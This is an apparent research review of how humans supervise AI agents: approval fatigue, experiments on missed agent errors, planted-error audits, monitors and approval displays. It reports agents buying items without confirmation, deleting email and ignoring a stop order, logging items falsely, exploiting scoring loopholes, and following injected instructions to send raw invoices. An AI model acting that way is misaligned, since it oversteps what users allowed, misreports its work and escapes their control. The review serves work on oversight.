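A user who approves actions automatically may have stopped paying attention, or may have shifted it to where it is more useful. The interruption rate alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 100 of 1,000 turns, and two users each interrupt 90 turns, a rate of 9%. If 80 of the first user's interruptions come in turns that are going wrong, that user catches 80% of the failures. If the second user interrupts at random, about nine interruptions will come in those turns, so that user catches about 9%.

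Approval rates are an ambiguous measure of how carefully people supervise agents. According to Anthropic's announcement of the automatic mode, Claude Code users approve 97% of the actions the agent requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the actions are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder when they have a real choice to make, although they may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

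Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command is more informative because the right answer was known. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue cannot be the main explanation for the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. The refusal rate may also have fallen because the people who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

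The test suggests that many users lose little protection when they stop approving each step, but it doesn't show whether they then catch failures by watching the run or reading the result. To find out, a company would need to measure what share of failing runs users interrupted, whether they did so before any harm, and how many failures were discovered only later. It could plant harmless errors in automatically approved runs and follow the same users over time on similar tasks. If users were becoming complacent, they would catch a smaller share of the errors as they gained experience, whereas if they had only changed how they supervise, the share would hold steady or rise. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such data.

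Some supervision happens before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls in advance and planned the work with the agent, as well as monitoring runs and reviewing results. A developer who gives an agent only a copy of a database can reasonably let it work unwatched, but would look careless to someone who saw only the record of approvals.

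### Experiments with agents that make errors

In the main experiments, between a third and two-thirds of the plans, answers, code or actions that people judged contained an error. That is far more than most users of current agents would expect, and people usually find errors more easily when errors are common. But participants had little to lose by missing an error.

The largest study, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), gave 248 people a simulated assistant that wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws. The table shows results for the 63 people who could not intervene, including how many trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

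| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

These people trusted flawed plans almost as often as correct ones, at 86% and 87% on average. The currency plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left out one transaction. Even among people who could edit this plan, only 10% to 13% got a correct result.

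Even with a good plan for the trip to Japan, the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people check each action raised the success rate from 6% to only about 23%. When people edited the three plans that were already correct, they made each slightly worse on average. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and got only about half of the tasks right. A current agent would make fewer such errors, but its plans would probably look at least as convincing.

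Naturally occurring errors can be just as easy to miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser. The participants ran three tasks at once, including one to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

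Participants had several chances to notice a problem with the aquarium task. One saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three went on to get the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents could get a different price. Two participants realised this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

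Another participant asked the agent for a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge an agent's finished answers, two-thirds of them wrong, using three kinds of summary. Depending on the summary, people recognized 39% to 65% of the wrong answers as wrong and 83% to 100% of the right ones as right. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, but each summary came with different tasks, so the flowchart may not have been the cause. In a third study, also with 12 people, a new display helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully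 more accurate. They also felt more confident when they missed an error.

People also miss errors when they are actively testing an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

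In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the required checks on the agent's code, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. But only 35 cases included a targeted check whose results could have exposed the defect. In five of those 35, people misread the results, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

One of the programs was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. To think of that test, they had to go beyond checking that the program ran and consider what it might get wrong.

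Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so long-time users of Claude Code may be no better at finding errors than newer users with the same programming skill.

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined what happened after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the very next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The six tasks came in two sets of three, each with one visible failure, and participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before the failure in their set. A quick return to their usual level of care, which would fit the two-speed model of trust in which a single success can restore most of what a failure took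 away, would therefore explain only part of the drop to 9%. Chance probably played a part, because the 11 cases came from only six people and the defects varied greatly in difficulty.

Detection rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their first results. Some of the increase may have been ordinary learning, but one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. People using an agent at work rarely get such clear warning that they have missed something.

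People without technical training may struggle to supervise an agent even when it describes its actions in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had an AI model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or require the agent to ask first.

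The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then let through 148 of the 245 actions that went too far (60%), and personally approved 133 of those 148. The group that had to review every action blocked about 20 percentage points more of such actions. The rule-setters faced an average of 11 requests instead of 18, so they should have done better if fatigue were the main problem. Yan compared whole systems, so the study cannot show why the rule-setters did worse. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the dangerous cases were already under control.

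### Two incidents

In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen through Instacart for $31.43, although he had asked it only to compare prices.

While Operator was searching, its behaviour would have matched the request. The first warning would have been its move from comparing eggs to checking out, which a user could have seen in the browser window but would easily have missed while doing something else. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before a purchase, and later acknowledged that the agent had failed to do so. A user who trusted this safeguard would have assumed that Operator had bought nothing because it hadn't asked. The only later signs were the order and the charge, which came too late to stop the purchase.

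In the second incident, which Yan describes, a safety researcher gave an open-source agent access to her real email inbox and told it to "confirm before acting". Nothing outside the agent enforced that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages without asking. The failure was easy to notice, and the researcher told the agent to stop, but it carried on. Closer attention could have prevented Fowler's purchase, but it was not enough here, so the value of watching a run also depends on having a working way to interrupt it.

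### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers who don't watch an agent work can still read its code before using it. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, an agent can submit its changes as a pull request, and someone must accept, or merge, the request before the changes become part of the project. According to Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public activity, people merged 87.5% of about 1.29 million pull requests from Codex between 22 June and 16 August 2026. Only 2.9% of the merged requests had a review recorded on GitHub.

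People may have read some of the other 97% too. Many projects have only one programmer, who may read the changes in an editor and merge them without leaving a review. To show that people check agents' code less carefully than other code, researchers would need the same figures for similar changes written by people. The merge rate also doesn't measure how often agents succeed, because people can merge code with defects they haven't noticed.

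The share of agent-written code that people keep is another indirect sign of how much they check. In SWE-chat, 59% of this code ended up in the saved project. The figure was 65% when the agent wrote virtually all of the saved code, a practice known as vibe coding, and 56% when the user and the agent wrote it together. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could mean either that the agent's work was better or that users examined it less.

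Security flaws give some reason to suspect that people scrutinize vibe-coded changes less. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded changes, compared with 0.15 in changes written jointly and 0.12 in those that people wrote themselves. Yet users objected to the agent's work about as often whether they were vibe coding or not. They may have complained about visible problems, such as a broken page, and overlooked flaws that did not affect how the program ran. The projects may also have differed in their exposure to security problems, and the scanner can raise false alarms. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over half in recent months, so any loss of scrutiny now affects much more code.

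*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier version of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 cases in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. This count leaves out failures that drew no objection. About 90% of the recorded cases took extra effort or reduced trust rather than causing irreversible damage. Only 9% reached a visible resolution, and 91% of those needed an explicit correction from the user.

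The last figure may make agents look worse at repairing their own errors than they are. Tang and colleagues counted a case only if the developer objected, so they missed errors that an agent fixed before anyone complained. They also missed errors that nobody noticed and errors that a developer corrected by hand without complaining.

Many developers use AI tools they do not fully trust. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools in their work, but more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). The survey asked about AI tools in general, not just agents, and respondents could not report errors they had never found.

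Companies may learn more by asking developers how carefully they checked each change than by asking how much they trust the agent. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, but they rated their checking as more thorough when they fixed it. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's tasks with each other, because people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others.

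## What helps supervisors anticipate and catch failures

Most remedies for missed failures either point people to the results they should check or make each check more likely to reveal an error. Experiments support several of these remedies, but usually under narrow conditions. For example, a warning helps only if people still act on it, and practice with failures helps mainly with the kinds people practised on.

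### Confidence signals and warnings

A confidence signal is a score for how likely a result is to be right. A company might set thresholds so that it accepts results that score 90 or more out of 100, has a person check those between 50 and 90, and has the agent decline any task that scores below 50. Declining prevents harm only if the score is available before the agent acts.

Take 1,000 tasks, 20 of which the agent gets wrong, and a signal that flags 80% of failures and 10% of successes for checking.

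| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Successes | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All tasks | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

About six in seven flags are false, but a flagged result is still 31 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. Someone who checked 114 flagged results would find 16 failures, compared with about two if they checked 114 results at random.

The earlier $5 check catches half of the failures it is used on and saves $1,000 for each one caught. Using it on all 1,000 results would save $5,000 after costs, while using it only on the results the signal flags would save $7,430. But if each failure cost $10,000, checking everything would save more, because even the unflagged results fail often enough (0.45%) to justify a $5 check.

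Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more failures but raise many more false alarms. If the scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, catching 19 of the 20 failures would take about 329 flags. The signal in this example, with a discrimination score of about 0.93, is also much better than most agents' judgement of their own work. The agent with the highest overall score in the Princeton tests had a discrimination score of 0.75. At that level, catching 16 of the 20 failures would take about 460 flags, and only one in 29 would mark a real failure.

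People who keep finding nothing wrong may stop responding. *From Sensing to Sense-Making* (2026), a review of wearable health sensors, describes how people in healthcare ignore, silence or work around frequent, unspecific alarms, even when they are technically correct. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, most people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. A user who checked the 114 flags about as often as flags were true would check about 16 and find two failures.

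Graded alarms are meant to prevent this by showing how serious or likely a problem is. In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested alarms whose colour or spoken wording indicated how likely a problem was, and found that they could help people divide their attention between monitoring and another task. With the same bell curves, if only 1% of successes set off a red flag, there would be 18 red flags in 1,000 tasks, and about eight would be correct. The other 96 flags would be amber and would catch eight more failures. A busy user could check only the red flags and still find 40% of all failures. But they might come to see amber as safe, although an amber result is about 18 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one.

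Chatbots and agents can also show uncertainty by highlighting doubtful passages or saying "I'm not sure". *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews experiments on both methods and concludes that only some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on a model appropriately.

A display that makes people doubt an AI system's wrong answers can also make them doubt its right ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw an AI system's predicted probabilities while solving reasoning puzzles recovered from 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for those who saw written explanations. But they also agreed with fewer of its correct answers (75.8% against 84.2%). Neither measure differed significantly across the types of support, so chance may explain both gaps. If the gaps are real, showing probabilities instead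 of explanations would improve overall accuracy only when the system is wrong more than about 28% of the time. With a system that is wrong 2% of the time, it would lower accuracy, because the extra correct answers people rejected would outnumber the extra errors they caught.

A warning is also of limited use to someone who can't do the task. People in that experiment solved only 24.6% of the puzzles on their own, so they would often have been unable to correct an error they suspected.

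### Telling people how often a system fails, and why

A short run of successes teaches people little about rare failures, so a company could tell them the failure rate. In the gambling experiment described earlier, people who knew the odds of a rare loss were half as likely to take the gamble as people who had to learn the odds from experience. But people do not simply adopt the figure they hear. Hutchinson's students knew that their adviser had been 90% reliable, yet their estimates seemed to start about ten percentage points lower.

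A single failure rate also doesn't show which results to check, and it may not apply to the user's own work. An agent that fails on 2% of a company's test tasks could fail on 10% of a customer's invoices if many of them are handwritten.

Telling people how reliable a system is can also make them less attentive when its reliability is high. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, put people in a driving simulator with an automated system that was 100%, 75% or 50% reliable. They described its reliability in positive or negative terms, much as one could call the same system "right three times in four" or "wrong one time in four". When the system was more reliable, drivers trusted it more but were less aware of what was happening around them. Each person completed 16 drives, so experience with the system may have contributed to these effects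 along with the description.

Drivers trusted the system more in events with false alarms than in events with misses, but they were more aware and did the task better in events with misses. So a disclosure that raises trust may not improve supervision.

Explaining why a system makes errors can have a similar drawback. In experiments that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated detector. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. Likewise, in the later study of writing assistants, people who learned more about how the assistant worked left more errors in their letters.

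An explanation of an agent's failures is more useful if it helps people decide when to check its work. Bowden's participants knew roughly when to expect poor performance, and they caught more failures at those times. A user who is told "this agent sometimes misreads documents" has a reason to forgive an error, but a user who is told "this agent misreads about one scanned table in ten" also knows to check scanned tables.

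### Letting people see failures in training

People take failures more seriously after experiencing them than after hearing about them. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with the spacecraft life-support simulation that Reichenbach and colleagues later used. Everyone was told that the diagnostic aid could fail, but only some people saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants later followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who had not seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

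*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a companion experiment with faults that the aid failed to report at all. The researchers trained 24 engineering students with ten faults. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure they knew about the misses. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

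| What the aid did | Students warned only | Students who had seen misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault for the first time | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |
| Missed a fault again | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |

By the second miss, the students who had only received a warning were doing almost as well as those who had been trained, apparently because they had learned from the first. Training therefore helped with the first failure, which could be the most important one if it deletes a database. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

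Seeing the aid miss faults in training did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. Across both groups, 74% followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had seen the aid miss faults looked at the system more often when no alarm was sounding, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses but not to watch for missed faults.

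This suggests that practice with an AI agent should cover each important kind of failure separately. A user who has seen an agent crash may be no better prepared for one that reports unfinished work as complete. These experiments also don't show how long the benefit lasts, because the students began work soon after training.

People can also become more careful without getting better at judging whether they have missed something. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found more hidden defects after seeing their first results, but their average confidence on tasks with hidden defects barely changed (4.17 out of 5 before and 4.09 after).

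### Planting errors in real work

Airports plant fake threats to give screeners regular practice at finding them. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under EU rules many airports retrain screeners who catch too few of the planted threats, and that these screeners must pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats.

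That figure may overstate how well they would find real weapons, because screeners who learn to spot fake images could score well without getting better at finding weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the planted images, and on average the screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with a weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a weapon in a bag.

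Planting targets in laboratory searches helps people find slightly more of the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, students found 68.7% of the real targets in ordinary work and 74.4% when the researchers added 50 displays with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones. Only 30 of the ordinary displays contained a target, so each student found fewer than two extra real targets on average.

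The planted targets also had to resemble the real ones. When every planted target was a T, students became better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at letters that shared features with the target planted most often. They did not look at more letters before giving up. A programmer who regularly finds planted security flaws might likewise search harder for security flaws and still miss a wrong total.

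The benefit did not depend on telling students whether they had found a planted target, which suggests the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because a planted target cannot make targets seem more common to someone who misses it.

Planted errors can also measure how many real ones get past reviewers. If reviewers catch a share *s* of the planted errors and find *r* real ones, the estimated number of real errors they missed is:

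*r*/*s* − *r*

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors (60%) and also find six real ones, they have probably missed about four real errors. Fifty planted errors give only a rough catch rate, so the number missed could reasonably be from two to seven. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, propose such a test in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). They want companies that use AI agents to develop new AI systems to plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and report how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Besides airport screening, they cite US clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose correct results are withheld from them alongside patients' samples.

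Apollo has planted failures to test the automatic monitors in Claude Code and Codex, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who work behind such monitors. The dangerous command that Anthropic planted tested an agent's users, not these reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so such a test would probably make reviewers look better than they are. Companies would also need a reliable way to remove planted flaws that nobody caught.

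### Making a system less reliable on purpose

Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, investigated whether people trust imperfect systems more appropriately. In two experiments with more than 500 people each, features such as explanations and extra control over a recommendation system could make people trust it too much. Lower-quality recommendations reduced this effect and left people more room to use their own judgement. In a later experiment with robots, lower reliability helped people recognise errors because they saw more of them.

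Making an agent fail more often on real work reduces the number of missed failures only if its user catches a much larger share of them. If an agent fails on 20 of 1,000 tasks and its user catches a third of the failures, about 13 get through. If the designer doubles the failures to 40, the user must catch more than two-thirds of them for fewer than 13 to get through, and must repair about 27 instead of seven. Planted targets raised detection by only about six percentage points in Becker's experiment. The alternating routine in the 1993 flight simulation produced a much larger difference, but people in that study saw failures every couple of minutes.

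Planted errors offer similar practice without this drawback, because software can remove any that the user misses. Lower reliability may make more sense when the main aim is learning, since a student may learn more by correcting an AI tutor than by copying from it. Rodriguez studied recommendation systems partly for their effect on how much users learned about the subject.

### Random audits and automatic tests

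A random audit checks some results whether or not anything looks wrong. It catches few rare failures. In the earlier example, an audit of 100 of the 886 unflagged results would have about a 62% chance of missing all four failures. But a company can learn how many failures its signal misses only by checking unflagged results. Reviewing flagged results shows how many flags are false.

Human reviewers at AI companies mostly see records that automatic monitors have flagged. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that its monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. They estimate that this is less than 0.01% of the activity on the platform the figures cover. To catch rare problems, random audits would need to cover many more records. If one unflagged record in 1,000 contained a serious problem, reviewers who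 read a random sample of 50 a week would find one about every 20 weeks.

People who can check only a few results may do better to check them thoroughly. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on repairs.

Automatic tests can check every result and don't get tired, but they detect only what someone designed them to detect. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who wouldn't trust a test just because it passed. The project deliberately recreated particular failures and confirmed that the corresponding tests failed. Its checks covered 69 of 84 relevant items (82%) from outside security guidance, so a perfect score on its own tests would not have ruled out the other 15 known kinds of problem.

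New kinds of failure are even harder to catch. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) continues Wu's study of the personal-assistant agent whose 22 incidents often went unreported. People looking at the output as users had discovered about 70% of those incidents, while tests had caught almost none of the failures that produced plausible but wrong output. The researchers built an automatic checker that looks for the known failure patterns every day. It can catch a repeat within 24 hours, whereas some of the original failures had gone unnoticed for as long as 60 days. But the checker caught none of the four incidents that the researchers had left out of its design to test it.

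It makes sense for software to test for known failures while people look for unfamiliar ones. This will work only if people use the time the tests save them to look for unfamiliar failures.

### Asking for fewer and better approvals

Approval requests often fail because there are too many of them and they show too little of what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what would happen. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

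Software can make fewer approval requests by learning from a user's past answers, but those answers may not show what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust, so an agent that learns from such approvals would treat fatigue as permission. Yan cites a review of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automatic review they can't inspect.

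A request can also look harmless because the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and tool are acceptable, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

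Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to decide whether to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The two most detailed displays contained the same facts, but one listed them in chronological order, while the other combined them into a statement of what the action would do, such as send a file built from raw invoices.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
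|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted difference from the full log was uncertain, ranging from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven unsafe requests out of 30 with each display.

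The better displays also took about twice as long as the short one. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, and many users would probably start clicking without reading. Ten requests would take under six minutes. Detailed requests are therefore practical only if the agent asks about a few important actions and handles the rest another way.

The display also depends on software that correctly traces what the agent has done. Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately and found that it detected 89% of 120 violations, so a person would get no warning about the rest. When the software blocked actions automatically, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work. For clear rules, automatic blocking may therefore work better than improving the requests shown to a person.

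### Making actions reversible and completion visible

A person does not need to catch a failure in advance if they can undo it. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches half of all failures. If each failure loses $1,000, checking is worthwhile when the agent fails more than 1% of the time. If an undo button cuts that loss to $20, checking is worthwhile only when the agent fails more than 50% of the time. Users could then save their attention for actions they can't reverse, such as payments, published posts and emails to customers. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that companies show in each request whether the user could recover from the action.

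Supervisors can still undo a failure only if they notice it in time. One failure in Wu's study took 60 days to find, and a service that keeps deleted files for 30 days would not have helped with a failure found that late. Even after someone notices, stopping an agent can take hours. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

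Users need evidence that the agent did the work to notice failures sooner, because the agent's own report may be wrong. A useful report on updating 15 files would include the recorded changes to all 15, so that a missing one was obvious. A separate program should record this evidence, as in Hossain and colleagues' system, which ignores the agent's description of its actions. For the pizza order described earlier, the evidence would have been the contents of the basket, not the agent's log.

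*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the output, so they need to supervise while the agent is working. A record of the run partly addresses this problem because a reviewer can examine what happened without having watched it. But a full record can be too long to read, and a short summary can hide the error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to solve this in their third study with a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It made people faster but not meaningfully more accurate.

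Agents' notes are worth reading, but they aren't proof. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes four incidents in which research agents exploited loopholes in how their work was scored. In two of them, the agents had stated the exploit in their notes or final messages before the operator found it in the scores. Reading what the agents wrote would have been an easy way to catch those two, but the operator would have needed another method for the others.

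## Whether predictable failures are better than rarer failures

A developer can improve an AI agent by making its failures rarer, or by confining them to tasks that users can recognise as risky. If the developer can't do both, the better choice depends on how much harm an unnoticed failure does, how many of the predictable failures users recognise, and what users can do instead of relying on the agent.

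### How much rarer the failures must be

In a comparison of two hypothetical systems, users recognise all of the predictable system's errors before accepting them and none of the unpredictable system's errors. Accepting a correct output gains *g*, accepting a wrong one loses *l*, and overriding the system neither gains nor loses anything.

If the predictable system has an error rate of *e*, its user accepts only the correct outputs and earns an average of (1 − *e*)*g* per task. If the unpredictable system has an error rate of *u*, its user accepts everything and earns:

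(1 − *u*)*g* − *ul* = *g* − *u*(*g* + *l*)

The unpredictable system is better when *g* − *u*(*g* + *l*) is greater than *g* − *eg*, which simplifies to:

*u* < *e* × *g* / (*g* + *l*)

In the assembly-line game by Bansal and colleagues, users gained 4 cents (*g*) for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents (*l*) for accepting a wrong one. With those payoffs, *g*/(*g* + *l*) is one fifth, so a system with 20% predictable errors earns the user the same 3.2 cents per task as one with 4% unpredictable errors. A recognised error costs the user only the 4 cents a correct answer would have earned. An accepted error costs those 4 cents and another 16, five times as much.

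Real users miss some predictable errors. If they miss a share *m* of them, they lose a further *mel* per task, and the break-even error rate rises to *e*(*g* + *ml*)/(*g* + *l*). If they miss a quarter, the break-even rate is 20% × (4 + 4)/20, or 8%.

Users may also override a share *n* of correct outputs needlessly, and an override may be worth some amount *h* instead of nothing. With both included, the unpredictable system is better when:

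*u* < [(*g* − *h*)(*e* + *n*(1 − *e*)) + *me*(*l* + *h*)] / (*g* + *l*)

The first part of the numerator is what users lose by overriding, and the second is the damage from predictable errors they miss. In the table, one assumption changes at a time from a baseline system with 20% predictable errors.

| Assumption | Break-even rate of unpredictable errors |
|---|---|
| Payoffs from the game, every error recognised | 4% |
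| Users miss a quarter of the errors | 8% |
| Users needlessly override a tenth of correct outputs | 5.6% |
| Accepting a wrong output costs 4 cents | 10% |
| Accepting a wrong output costs 76 cents | 1% |
| An override earns 2 cents | 2% |
| Users who override answer for themselves and are right a quarter of the time | 15% |

Predictability is more valuable when users have a good fallback, because they can still complete the task when they expect the agent to fail. A user who is right only a quarter of the time loses an average of 11 cents by answering for themselves, only 5 cents less than by accepting the error.

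Higher stakes favour predictability only if users catch nearly all of the predictable errors. Suppose an agent makes predictable errors on 2% of tasks, and accepting a wrong output costs $4 instead of 16 cents. If users recognise every error, an unpredictable agent must fail on less than 0.02% of tasks to be better. If they miss a quarter of the errors, that threshold rises to about 0.5%, because users then accept wrong outputs from the predictable agent on 0.5% of tasks.

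Needless overrides matter more as agents improve, because there are more correct outputs to reject. With the game's payoffs, an agent with 2% predictable errors is worth the same as one with 0.4% unpredictable errors. If users also reject 5% of the first agent's correct outputs, it is worth the same as one with 1.4% unpredictable errors.

The comparison so far assumes that users of the unpredictable system never check its work. If a check costs 0.2 cents and catches half the errors, checking everything raises the break-even rate in the original example from 4% to 5%. Knowing where errors will occur therefore matters less to users when checks are cheap and effective.

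### How predictable agents' failures are

It is easier to predict which tasks an agent will fail than which attempts at a task will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, compared repeated attempts by the same agents at the same tasks. In their example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. Someone who rated every attempt at the second task as riskier than every attempt at the first, without distinguishing between attempts at the same task, would have a discrimination score of 0.90 across all 20 attempts, but only 0.50, no better than chance, within either task.

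Across thousands of tasks, a predictor that used only each agent's failure rate on each task scored up to 0.945. Monitors that examined the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 at distinguishing failed from successful attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite a predictor that scored 0.84 on new programming tasks before the agent started.

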